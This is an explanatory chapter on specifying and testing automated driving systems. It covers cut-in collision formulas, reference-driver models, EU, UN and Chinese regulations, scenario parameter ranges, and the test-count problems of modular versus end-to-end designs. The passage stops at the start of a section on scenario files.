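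A requirement can have all these qualities and still be useless, so Neurohr and colleagues add validity. Tests at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, show what can go wrong. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report putting Waymo's Level 4 system through track tests that consumer and government bodies had written for driver assistance. The tests were meant to provoke emergency manoeuvres, but the vehicle often slowed down before any conflict arose. For example, it detected a child dummy behind parked cars before the dummy stepped out. In the Euro NCAP cut-in test, the engineers reduced the distance from 7.5 to 3 metres to try to force a reaction.

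The vehicle avoided a collision in every run. Waymo was testing its own product in a handful of situations, so this is weak evidence of safety, but it is better evidence about how to write requirements. Under a criterion such as "brakes at 6 m/s² or more", the vehicle would have failed because it drove cautiously, so it is usually better to require an outcome than an action. The engineers also found that the test procedures left out details that matter to an ADS. For example, the vehicle slowed for a junction near the test site, and they had to delete the junction from its map to run the test as intended.

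Neurohr and colleagues name the four qualities but give no procedure for establishing them. Software can find some contradictions if the developer writes the requirements in a formal notation, and reviewers can catch some incorrect requirements. Completeness is harder to establish because any scenario missing from the list leaves a gap in the requirements, and validity remains a matter of judgement.

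### What testers can measure

Developers run most of their tests in simulation, and there are too many for people to watch, so software has to judge the results. Neurohr and colleagues therefore want the key elements of each requirement to be observable in the virtual environment. Gaps, speeds and collisions are easy to measure because the simulator knows the position of every object. A simulator cannot compute whether passengers feel safe, so the developer needs a measurable substitute. The EU regulation has one for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, it limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² and the rate of change of that acceleration to 5 m/s³, except in an emergency.

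The simulator also has to model the relevant conditions. If it doesn't model spray, for example, developers can't use it to determine whether the vehicle brakes in time behind a truck on a wet road. Developers check separately whether the model matches reality by comparing the simulation with real-world measurements.

Measurements are less exact outside simulation. On a test track, both cars can carry precise positioning equipment, but if the measured gap could be off by half a metre, the tester cannot tell whether a run close to the limit passed. On a public road, the tester may have only the automated vehicle's own sensors. If glare hides the other car from those sensors, the requirement will appear never to have applied.

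### When a collision is avoidable

The number missing from "a collision threatens" comes from a short calculation. Suppose the other car crosses the lane marking and holds its speed, and the automated vehicle is approaching it at a closing speed *v*. The reference driver does nothing for a reaction time *t*, during which the gap shrinks by *v·t*. The driver then brakes at a constant rate *a*. The closing speed falls steadily from *v* to zero in *v/a* seconds, so it averages *v*/2, and the gap shrinks by a further *v²/(2a)*. The driver avoids the collision if

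**gap > *v·t + v²/(2a)***

The requirement could read: "If a slower car cuts in on a dry, straight motorway and holds its speed, and the gap at the lane marking exceeds the distance the reference driver needs, the automated vehicle must not collide with it." At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the example's reference driver needs 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 metres, so the vehicle must avoid every collision when the gap is larger than that.

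Only the closing speed matters, so the answer is the same at 30 and 20 m/s as at 25 and 15 m/s. This no longer holds if the other car brakes after cutting in, so that case needs a separate requirement.

The developer chose the values of *t* and *a*, and other values give other answers:

| Reference driver | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed at 10 m/s | If the ADS hits the car after a 20-metre cut-in |
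|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 15.8 m | Fails |
| Quicker reaction | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 13.3 m | Fails |
| Slower reaction | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 23.3 m | Excused |
| Harder braking | 0.75 s | 8 m/s² | 13.8 m | Fails |
| Gentler braking | 0.75 s | 4 m/s² | 20.0 m | Just excused |

A worse reference driver makes the test easier, because more collisions count as unavoidable. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds one metre to the range of initial gaps at which a collision counts as unavoidable. The assumption about braking matters more at higher closing speeds. At 20 m/s, the reference driver covers 15 metres while reacting and 33.3 metres while braking.

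The formula also sets no requirement for gaps below the limit. With a gap of 12 metres, the reference driver cannot avoid the collision, so a requirement that covers only avoidable collisions would accept an ADS that did not brake at all. The developer can fix this by requiring that the ADS hit the other car no faster than the reference driver would. With 4.5 metres left for braking, the reference driver would hit it at about 6.8 m/s.

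### Which driver to compare with

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Where no more specific rule applies, the minimum standard is the performance of a "competent and careful human driver". The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, took effect in January 2023 and contains two independent mathematical models of such a driver. Manufacturers and authorities can use these models as guidance on whether a cut-in was preventable.

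One of the models works much like the formula. The driver notices the cut-in once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres on noticing the cut-in. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide, moves sideways at 1 m/s and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it crosses the marking almost half a second later. The limit at the marking is therefore about 16 metres, almost the same as in the example. The driver in the other model brakes gently while the risk is still building, so the two models can give different results on whether a particular cut-in was preventable.

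Waymo uses a stricter model of a good driver in its collision avoidance testing, which Kusano and colleagues described in 2022. The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Few real drivers are that attentive all the time. The model's reaction time depends on when the developing situation would surprise an attentive person. A car that drifts over slowly with its indicator on gives such a person more warning than one that swerves. Waymo runs the ADS and the model through the same simulated conflicts and compares their collisions and risk of serious injury. It builds these conflicts from track tests, road driving and synthetic sensor data.

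In a related Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the attentive-driver model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The ADS avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The benchmark seems demanding, since the model avoided most of the collisions, but the set of crashes was small, and Waymo built the model, the simulator and the vehicle. Waymo also judges groups of scenarios together, so the ADS can pass even if it hits a car that the model would have avoided, as long as it does better in other scenarios. Under the avoidable-collision formula, each run passes or fails separately.

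For cut-ins, the EU regulation bases its requirement on a machine's response instead of a human driver's. It assumes that the vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². The vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, exceeds a limit that grows with the closing speed. This applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres. If the other vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s, this equals 13.8 metres at the lane marking, so the EU rule is about two metres stricter than the example's reference driver.

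Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers get a much more lenient limit, because the regulation assumes they brake at only 2.4 m/s² for a cut-in. At 10 m/s they need about 22 metres. A shuttle bus with standing passengers could therefore hit a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead without breaking this rule, while a car with belted passengers could not. This is a reasonable way to resolve a conflict between two requirements, since hard braking can injure standing passengers.

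The limits apply in all weather, which makes them harder to meet. On a wet road where it could brake at only 4 m/s², a car would need 15 metres instead of 10.8, so it would have to start braking before the other car was 30 cm into its lane. A manufacturer may use other parameters if it documents its assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

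The phrase "careful and competent" has also caused difficulty in the United Kingdom, where the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made it the benchmark. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues report in *Statement of Safety Principles public perceptions research* that consultation and research still found no clear definition. Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission discussed two alternatives: a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and a standard safer than the average driver. Some of the people it consulted thought all three standards were too low.

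### Targets based on crash rates

A developer can start from the harm that human drivers cause instead of from an imagined driver. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative target for putting a system on the market. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used comes to about 3.3 deaths per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour, so the EU target is roughly three times stricter.

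As with Kalra and Paddock's distances, a test fleet could not realistically drive long enough to check this target before release, so the developer has to divide it among scenarios. Suppose the developer allots cut-ins 1% of the permitted risk, or one death in a billion hours, and a cut-in too close for the reference driver happens once in 10,000 hours. Then at most one in 100,000 of those cut-ins can be allowed to cause a death. Testers can work with this figure, but its reliability depends on how well the developer knows how often close cut-ins happen and how likely a given impact is to be fatal.

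The target has the advantage over a reference driver of covering all situations, including those in which a careful driver could not have avoided a crash. An ADS could match the reference driver in every cut-in and still be dangerous if its driving led others to cut in more often. The disadvantage is that the target can be met even if some road users are worse off. A vehicle that never drives drunk or tired might meet it comfortably while hitting more motorcyclists than human drivers do. Average crash rates also include crashes by drunk and tired drivers, so matching those rates is a weaker achievement than matching a careful driver.

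Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This seems the best available approach, although it is also the most work.

### Formal rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the supplier Mobileye published in 2017, defines safe behaviour with mathematical rules. One rule sets a following distance long enough for the vehicle to stop without hitting the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. At the speeds in the example, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the automated vehicle needs 97.5 metres to stop. If the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, 72.5 metres.

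The RSS distance is more than four times the 15.8 metres from the avoidable-collision formula, because the formula assumes that the other car holds its speed. A cut-in at 20 metres violates the RSS distance, but under the rules the driver who cut in is to blame. The automated vehicle must start braking at the agreed rate within the reaction time and continue until the distance is safe again. A tester can check exactly whether it does so. If every road user obeyed the rules, no such collisions would happen.

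Neurohr and colleagues mention RSS only briefly and question whether the model can be implemented in the real world. Its guarantee holds only if the vehicle has correct distances and speeds, which a camera facing low sun may not provide. The developer must also decide how hard to assume other cars can brake. If the developer assumes very hard braking, the vehicle keeps gaps so long that drivers on a busy motorway will keep moving into them. Assuming milder braking shortens the gaps but leaves the vehicle unprotected against a driver who brakes harder. RSS therefore requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a reference driver. It is also a narrower standard, because a vehicle can be blameless under RSS and still hit a car that a careful driver would have avoided.

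### What the law demands

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel sets of rules for Levels 3 to 5. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two sets because countries have joined different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and becomes binding only when a country writes it into its own law.

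The EU's own regulation covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a predefined area, on a predefined route between hubs, and in automated valet parking. Level 3 cars on motorways come under Regulation 157. In August 2026, China announced a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, excluding automated parking (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard, GB 44721, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

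| | UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | China's GB 44721 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving standard | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services; numerical limits for cut-ins | Stronger driving capability; a Level 3 vehicle must reach a minimal-risk condition if the user fails to take over |
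| Testing | Simulation, closed track and real-world driving | Authority conducts or witnesses physical tests; simulation alone is not enough | Simulation, field and road tests |
| Safety management | Audited system for the whole life cycle, plus a safety case | Certified system; certificate valid for up to three years | Safety assurance throughout the life cycle |
| Monitoring | On-board data storage; prompt reports of critical events; annual safety data | Immediate notice of critical events; annual reports | Level 3 vehicles check that the driver is ready to take over |
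| Source | Sandhu and colleagues | European Commission | China Daily; GlobalAutoRegs |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect roughly a month after the vote, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

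The new UN rules leave much of the work on acceptance criteria to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed text for the accompanying guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or both. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different reaction times for the same cut-in, and the authority would have to judge their reasons.

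This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it brings back the problem of vague requirements such as "keep a safe distance". For example, the draft UN Regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed clearer guidance on that phrase in April 2026, because a vehicle may join a motorway from a slip road correctly and still make others adjust their speed.

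EU authorities have more information for their calculations. In the required cut-in tests, they must vary the gap and closing speed to include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. They must also vary the other vehicle's sideways speed, and use motorcycles and bicycles as well as cars where the ODD includes them and suitable test targets exist.

For valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the reference driver. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with anything in its path in the direction of travel, at a speed set by the manufacturer, up to 30 km/h. With the braking that the EU assumes for cut-ins, a car at 30 km/h needs almost 8 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a pillar 5 metres ahead, the car must drive no faster than about 23 km/h there. The requirement therefore gives the developer a speed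 limit to build into the design.

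## Design stage: parameter ranges for scenarios and a system that can be tested in parts

In the design stage, the developer uses the functional scenarios and the safety requirements to design both the space of possible tests and the system itself, meaning its parts and the information they exchange. To define the space of tests, the developer turns each functional scenario into a logical scenario, which has parameters and ranges from which testers will later pick values. The two designs affect each other. For example, the height of the sun is worth varying in the tests if the system uses a camera. If the system consists of separate parts, the team can test each part with fewer parameters than the whole vehicle needs.

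### From words to parameters

Developers go through the scene layer by layer to avoid missing parameters, using the same six layers as in the hazard analysis checklist. A developer who reads "a slower car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle" will think of speeds and a gap, but not necessarily of the sun or the guardrail. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with five layers, to which other researchers added digital information as a sixth. The PEGASUS project used the six layers to describe motorways. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extended them to cities, which required more types of moving object and the states of traffic lights.

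The boundaries between the layers have changed over time. In the PEGASUS version, according to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), traffic infrastructure forms the second layer. In the later version, which *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) adopts, objects that guide traffic belong to the first layer, and the second contains roadside structures. A speed-limit sign can therefore be in different layers in two databases. This matters only when two teams exchange scenarios or compare how well they have covered each layer.

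For the cut-in, the later version might lead to the following ten parameters. The ranges are illustrative.

| Layer | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic guidance | Lane width | 3.5 to 3.75 m |
| Roadside structures | Distance from the lane to the guardrail | 0.5 to 3 m |
| Temporary changes | Lane width lost to roadworks | 0 to 0.75 m |
| Moving objects | Speed of the automated vehicle | 22 to 36 m/s |
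| | Closing speed | 0 to 15 m/s |
| | Gap when the other car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 60 m |
| | Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s |
| Weather and light | Height of the sun (negative at night) | −10° to 60° |
| | Hardest braking the road surface allows | 4 to 9 m/s² |
| Digital information | Delay of a radio warning | 0 to 2 s |

Closing speed is a better parameter than the two cars' separate speeds, because together with the gap it determines whether the reference driver can avoid a collision. Separate speed ranges would also need a condition that the other car is slower, which a closing-speed range starting at zero makes unnecessary.

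Ten parameters are still very few. Menzel and colleagues point out that the description of a truck alone may need dimensions, weight and engine power. The developer has to leave out most details like these, and a bad omission is hard to notice later because no test varies the missing quantity. Varying one parameter at a time in a simulator shows which ones have little effect on their own, but some of those matter in combination with others. For example, the guardrail might make no difference until a car drives right beside it and the radar merges the two reflections.

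### How far the ranges should extend

Recorded traffic is the obvious source for the parameter ranges. Riedmaier and colleagues describe drone recordings, which do not disturb traffic but cover only about 400 metres of road. A car at 30 m/s crosses that stretch in about 13 seconds, just long enough for a typical scenario, which in their experience lasts around 10 seconds.

The smallest and largest recorded values make poor limits, because another week of recording would probably widen them. They may also fall short of the EU regulation, which requires an ADS to cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its ODD. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) summarizes these as including scenarios that developers derive or extrapolate from the description, as well as those in the data. The phrase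 "reasonably foreseeable" does not specify how far to extrapolate.

A developer could keep a fixed share of the recorded cut-ins, such as 99.9%, and treat the rest as unforeseeable. At 99.9%, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each meet one cut-in a day would still meet ten outside the range every day. If the excluded cut-ins are the closest ones, they are also the most dangerous.

A safer approach combines the data with reasoning about what can happen on the road. A truck at 80 km/h that moves out in front of an automated vehicle at 130 km/h produces a closing speed of 14 m/s, so a limit of 15 m/s covers it. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the reference driver needs 30 metres on a dry road and just over 39 metres on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s². A cut-in more than 60 metres ahead leaves at least 20 metres to spare, so the developer can reasonably end the range of cut-in distances at 60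 metres.

However, a vehicle that leaves a slip road at only 50 km/h would produce a closing speed of 22 m/s, above the limit of 15 m/s. The reference driver would then need about 77 metres on the wet road, so extending the range of closing speeds means extending the range of distances too. The developer could extend both ranges or write a separate logical scenario for slow vehicles that join the motorway, but would need a good reason to do neither.

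The ranges should also include collisions that nobody could avoid. When the range of gaps is plotted against the range of closing speeds, the reference driver cannot avoid a collision in about 14% of the plotted area on a dry road. Testers need these cases to compare the automated vehicle's impact speed with the reference driver's.

### How often each combination occurs

A range covers what can happen, and a probability distribution adds how often it happens. PEGASUS grouped recorded situations into logical scenarios and calculated how frequently their values occurred, according to Li (2020), in *A Scenario-Based Development Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Li also gives the formula for a common way of doing this, kernel density estimation:

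***f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *K*ₕ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)**

Here the *xᵢ* are the *n* recorded values, such as gaps, and *K*ₕ is a bump whose width depends on *h*. The developer centers a bump on each recorded value and averages the bumps, which gives a smooth curve that is highest where the recorded values are most concentrated.

The choice of *h* matters most where data is scarce. Suppose the recorded gaps are 18, 22, 25, 40 and 55 metres, and the bumps are bell curves. With *h* at 5 metres, the estimated density at a gap of 8 metres is 0.0025 per metre. With *h* at 2 metres, it is about 17,000 times smaller. A real data set has thousands of cut-ins, but few are dangerously close, so the estimated density at short gaps still depends heavily on the developer's choice of *h*.

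Treating the parameters as independent causes further errors. Suppose 5% of cut-ins have a gap under 16 metres and 5% have a closing speed above 10 m/s. If the two were independent, one cut-in in 400 would have both. Drivers who are much slower than the traffic behind them may wait for a larger gap, which would make the combination rarer. At the end of a short slip road they may have to accept a small gap, which would make it more common there. Menzel and colleagues give the example of lane width, which varies with the radius of a curve.

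Measuring such dependence takes a lot of data. If the developer divides each of four parameters into ten steps, there are 10,000 combinations, so 10,000 recorded cut-ins would average only one per combination. Neurohr and colleagues ask for evidence that the distributions are valid and generalize beyond the measured locations. Good methods exist for fitting a distribution, but a good fit to common cut-ins is weak evidence that it also fits rare ones.

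Riedmaier and colleagues explain that distributions let testers weight results by how often each scenario occurs and estimate the probability of an accident, while results from values spread evenly over a range support only a general statement about how much of the range the tests covered. But Neurohr and colleagues warn against using frequency to decide which values to keep, since that assumes that common scenarios are the relevant ones, and an unlikely combination may be critical. At this stage, it is best to keep the full range and attach the distribution to it.

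### Ten billion cut-ins

Ten values for each of the ten parameters give 10¹⁰ combinations. At one second per run, simulating them all would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish in four months, which a large company might accept once, but not after every software change. Two more parameters would raise the time on those thousand computers to 32 years.

Real estimates are much higher. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, engineers at the carmaker Opel, gives about 8 × 10²³ combinations for the cut-in alone. The figure comes from Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Running them all at a million per second would take 25 billion years.

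The cut-in is only one functional scenario, and its variants also multiply. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) note that *n* independent yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ classes of scenario. Five features, such as whether the other vehicle is a truck and whether the road is curved, give 32 kinds of cut-in. Schallau and colleagues arrange the features in a tree that rules out impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with one lane. They can also measure coverage for each of the six layers separately. With four features in each of three layers, this leaves 48 combinations to cover instead of 4,096, but it misses combinations across layers, such as a truck and a low sun.

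Even ten values per parameter may not be enough. Ten evenly spaced gaps from 5 to 60 metres are about 6 metres apart. Suppose an ADS reacts in 0.85 seconds instead of the reference driver's 0.75 and then brakes equally hard. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs a gap of 16.8 metres to avoid a collision, while the reference driver needs 15.8, so it violates the requirement at gaps between those distances. It would still pass at all 100 combinations of ten gaps and ten closing speeds, because none has a gap between the distances the two need at that closing speed. A criterion that also compares impact speeds can partly replace a finer grid. It would expose this ADS in the run with an 11-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, where the ADS hits the other car at 8.3 m/s and the reference driver hits it at 7.5 m/s.

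Pairwise testing saves far more runs by covering every pair of values from two different parameters instead of every combination of all ten values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 pairs of values, which makes 4,500 pairs of values. One run covers 45 of them, so at least 100 runs are necessary. In practice the number is somewhat higher because some pairs inevitably repeat across runs, but testing still takes a few minutes instead of 317 years.

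Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. A set of 100 runs includes every pair of values but at most 10% of the 120,000 triples. Suppose the ADS fails only when the gap is under 18 metres, the closing speed is at least 10 m/s and the sun is at one particular height out of ten. Three of the ten gaps and four of the ten closing speeds meet the first two conditions, so the tests must include all 12 of those pairs. On average, only about one of those runs would have the sun at the right height, and there might be none. Covering all triples would take at least 1,000 runs, which is still manageable, but those runs could miss a failure that needs four conditions.

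Nobody knows how many conditions it takes to make an ADS fail. Riedmaier and colleagues consider n-wise sampling, which includes pairwise testing, applicable only with coarse steps between parameter values and for fairly simple systems such as lane-keeping assistants. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), a framework for writing simulated tests, combines n-wise sampling with low-dispersion sequences, which spread values over a continuous range without leaving large gaps. This helps with the coarse steps, but not with failures that take many conditions at once.

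### Testing the system in parts

The developer can also reduce the number of tests by building the ADS from modules that can be tested separately. These modules handle tasks such as sensing the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do, and operating the brakes. The height of the sun affects the camera but not the brakes, so the developer does not need to test the brakes at ten different sun heights.

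*Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach's 2020 dissertation, turns this idea into a method. The developer divides the driving function into independent layers, defines the interfaces between them, and sets criteria for judging each layer. Next, the developer assigns each parameter to the layers it influences and generates separate test cases for each layer. The developer runs these tests in the implementation stage.

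The developer has to derive the criteria for the parts from the criterion for the whole system. In the cut-in, the ADS must avoid every collision that the reference driver would avoid, and it does so if it reacts within 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The developer can divide the 0.75 seconds among the parts, as in the table, which shows one possible division for a dry road.

| Part | Parameters that affect it | Criterion |
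|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Guardrail, roadworks, gap, closing speed, sun, road surface (through spray), radio delay | Reports the other car within 0.3 s of its crossing the lane marking |
| Prediction | Lane width, roadworks, duration of the lane change, closing speed | Recognizes the cut-in within a further 0.2 s |
| Planning | Own speed, closing speed, gap, road surface | Requests braking at 6 m/s² within a further 0.1 s |
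| Action | Own speed, road surface | Brakes at 6 m/s² within a further 0.15 s |

With ten values per parameter, sensing needs 10⁷ runs, prediction and planning need 10⁴ each, and action needs 100. This reduces the total from ten billion runs to about ten million, and the testing time from 317 years to 116 days. Nearly all of these runs are for sensing, but the team can reuse many of them for other motorway scenarios.

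Testing the parts separately does not reduce the number of runs if the team was already planning to use pairwise testing. Pairwise coverage takes at least 100 runs for the whole system and at least 100 for each of the four parts, so testing all the parts takes at least 400. The runs for single parts may take fewer resources, and the team could argue that a simple part needs less coverage than the whole system, but it would need evidence. Amersbach found that the method can cut the number of test cases by up to two orders of magnitude, and that the saving depends strongly on the required coverage and on the size of the steps between values. The dissertation does not establish how much coverage is necessary or how large the steps should be, so a developer cannot yet know how much the method will save.

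### When the parts pass and the vehicle fails

The method assumes that if every part meets its criterion, the whole vehicle meets its own. This assumption can fail at the interface between parts. Suppose the sensing module measures the gap from a sensor behind the windscreen, while the planning module treats it as measured from the front bumper. Each module meets its specification, but the planner overestimates the gap by about two metres. At a gap of 17 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that error is enough to turn a near miss into a collision if the planner brakes only as hard as the overestimated gap requires.

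The criteria can also omit something the next part needs. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the pedestrian early enough to meet almost any limit on detection time, but it kept changing its classification of her and so failed to predict her path correctly. To catch this, a sensing requirement would have had to cover the stability of the classification as well as its speed.

Feedback is another difficulty, because what the vehicle senses depends on what it has just done. When a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera's view shifts. A sensing module that passed every test with recordings of smooth driving may then stop detecting the other car, and the planner may release the brakes. Neither module's tests would include this sequence unless someone had thought of it.

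Separate criteria can also be too strict. If sensing takes 0.35 seconds and planning takes 0.05, the vehicle still reacts in time, although sensing fails its test. The developer can shift the limits, but only after checking that the faster part is fast in every scenario where the slower one is slow.

Testing the system in parts helps find faults early and reduces the number of whole-vehicle tests needed, but it cannot replace them. The team should choose the remaining whole-vehicle tests to stress the interfaces between parts. For example, a test with low sun and hard braking is more useful for this than another test with good visibility.

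### One network in place of the modules

In an end-to-end system, a single neural network takes in sensor data and produces a planned path or commands for steering and braking. Developers train it on examples of driving and don't write interfaces between modules by hand, so two modules cannot measure the same gap from different points.

With an end-to-end network, testers lose the points at which they could check intermediate results. If a modular system brakes late for another car because of glare, a tester can see that the sensing module reported the car late. With an end-to-end network, the tester sees only the late braking. Some networks also output a list of detected objects, but the driving commands may not depend on that list, so a correct list is weak evidence of a sound decision.

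The limit of 0.3 seconds for sensing no longer applies, and the parameters can no longer be divided among parts. The height of the sun could influence how hard the network brakes as well as what it detects. In the example, the ten million runs for separate parts become ten billion again. Retraining makes this worse, since it can change the network's behaviour in any scenario. In a modular system, a change to the brake controller mainly affects braking tests and a selection of whole-vehicle tests.

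Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, studied how much this worries people who test such systems. They used an interactive rapid review, in which practitioners choose the questions, researchers search the literature quickly, and the practitioners judge the findings. All 21 practitioners worked at one carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 questions. Five, only one of whom had helped write the questions, rated them from 1 to 5 for importance and urgency.

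| Question, in short | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the architecture, end-to-end or modular, affect the testing strategy? | 4.40 |
| How can we argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.40 |
| How do we establish that simulations are credible? | 4.20 |
| How do we adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end systems? | 4.00 |
| How can we reuse safety evidence after retraining and software updates? | 3.80 |
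| How do we test the quality of data? | 3.60 |
| How can we argue that the testing of an ADS is complete? | 3.40 |
| How do we define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.40 |
| How do we handle an infinite space of scenarios? | 3.20 |
| Which coverage metrics can we use? | 3.20 |
| How do we cover the ODD and its rare cases? | 2.80 |
| What amount of coverage counts as enough testing? | 2.80 |

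Song and colleagues connect the two top ratings with the growing use of end-to-end designs. The ratings also suggest that the raters were concerned about the architecture itself, since the question about complete testing scored 3.40 for an ADS in general and 4.40 for an end-to-end one. The loss of module tests would explain this difference, and the question about unit testing also scored highly. With only five raters, though, a small change could alter the order. If one person had rated the question about simulation a point higher, it would have tied for first place.

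The practitioners who asked about data quality also said that data is the requirement. A developer of a modular system can write "recognize the cut-in within 0.2 seconds" and check the code against it. For a trained network, the examples of cut-ins in the training data partly replace that written requirement, so an error in the data has the same effect as an error in a requirement. In a waterfall process, a team would therefore have to review the data as carefully as it reviews the written requirements.

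### What researchers have offered so far

Song and colleagues searched for research on the two top questions and kept 17 of the 1,389 papers they found. Sixteen concerned the first question and one the second. All 16 describe ways to generate critical scenarios, which are especially dangerous or difficult ones. Eight search the parameter space, and four use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions or changes to the surroundings cause trouble. Two use generative models to create images or video, and two alter the appearance of existing scenes.

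That is useful, but the practitioners asked how the choice of architecture should change the testing strategy, and a tool that finds dangerous cut-ins is equally useful for a modular system. Part of the mismatch comes from the search. A preliminary search with keywords close to the original question found few papers, so the team broadened the keywords to cover methods of testing end-to-end systems in general. A rapid review also looks for the most relevant papers rather than all of them. The result is therefore good evidence that research concentrates on generating scenarios, but weaker evidence that nobody has studied how architecture should change the testing strategy.

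Two of the methods offer some of the benefits of module tests without requiring testers to know where sensing ends and planning begins. CADiffusion edits camera images to disturb the detection of lane markings while keeping the geometry of the road. The practitioners liked being able to change the camera images without affecting the other sensors, which would help them trace a failure to one sensor. CCTest uses braking distances and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation that a vehicle should still be able to manage. For the cut-in at 10 m/s, the same reasoning would give a gap just above 15.8 metres. The practitioners considered such boundary cases highly valuable because they show the differences between systems most clearly.

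They doubted some other methods because the scenarios seemed unrealistic, such as changes to individual pixels that a real camera might never record. Other methods required long toolchains that would be hard to integrate with the company's own. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, so methods that vary parameters would not work on them. This is a practical reason to write logical scenarios in the design stage instead of relying on recordings.

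The only paper on completeness, by Pathrudkar and colleagues, concerns the space of tests rather than the network. Its method, SAFR-AV, takes a driving skill such as changing lane, finds matching scenarios in real recordings, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. This is close to designing a logical scenario with a joint distribution, and it has the same difficulties. The practitioners found it highly relevant but said that real scenarios have too many parameters to cover comprehensively, and that the relations between parameters are complex and non-linear. It was also unclear what level of coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and what it would imply about safety.

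None of the 16 considerations that Neurohr and colleagues list concerns the system's architecture. They cite Amersbach and Winner's work on decomposition, but only for the warning that gaps between test values can hide safety violations. This omission is serious for a developer in the design stage, because the choice between modules and a single network determines whether there can be evidence from separate parts. A developer who wants to use such evidence in the safety case has to settle the interfaces and their criteria before anyone writes the software.

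## Implementation stage: executable scenarios and tests of unfinished software

In the implementation stage, developers build the system and turn the logical scenarios from the design stage into files that a simulator can run. They use these files to test each piece of software as soon as it exists. They start from the parameter ranges, the interfaces between modules and the criteria for each module. By the end, they have scenario files, a working system and the first test results.

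### From parameter ranges to a file

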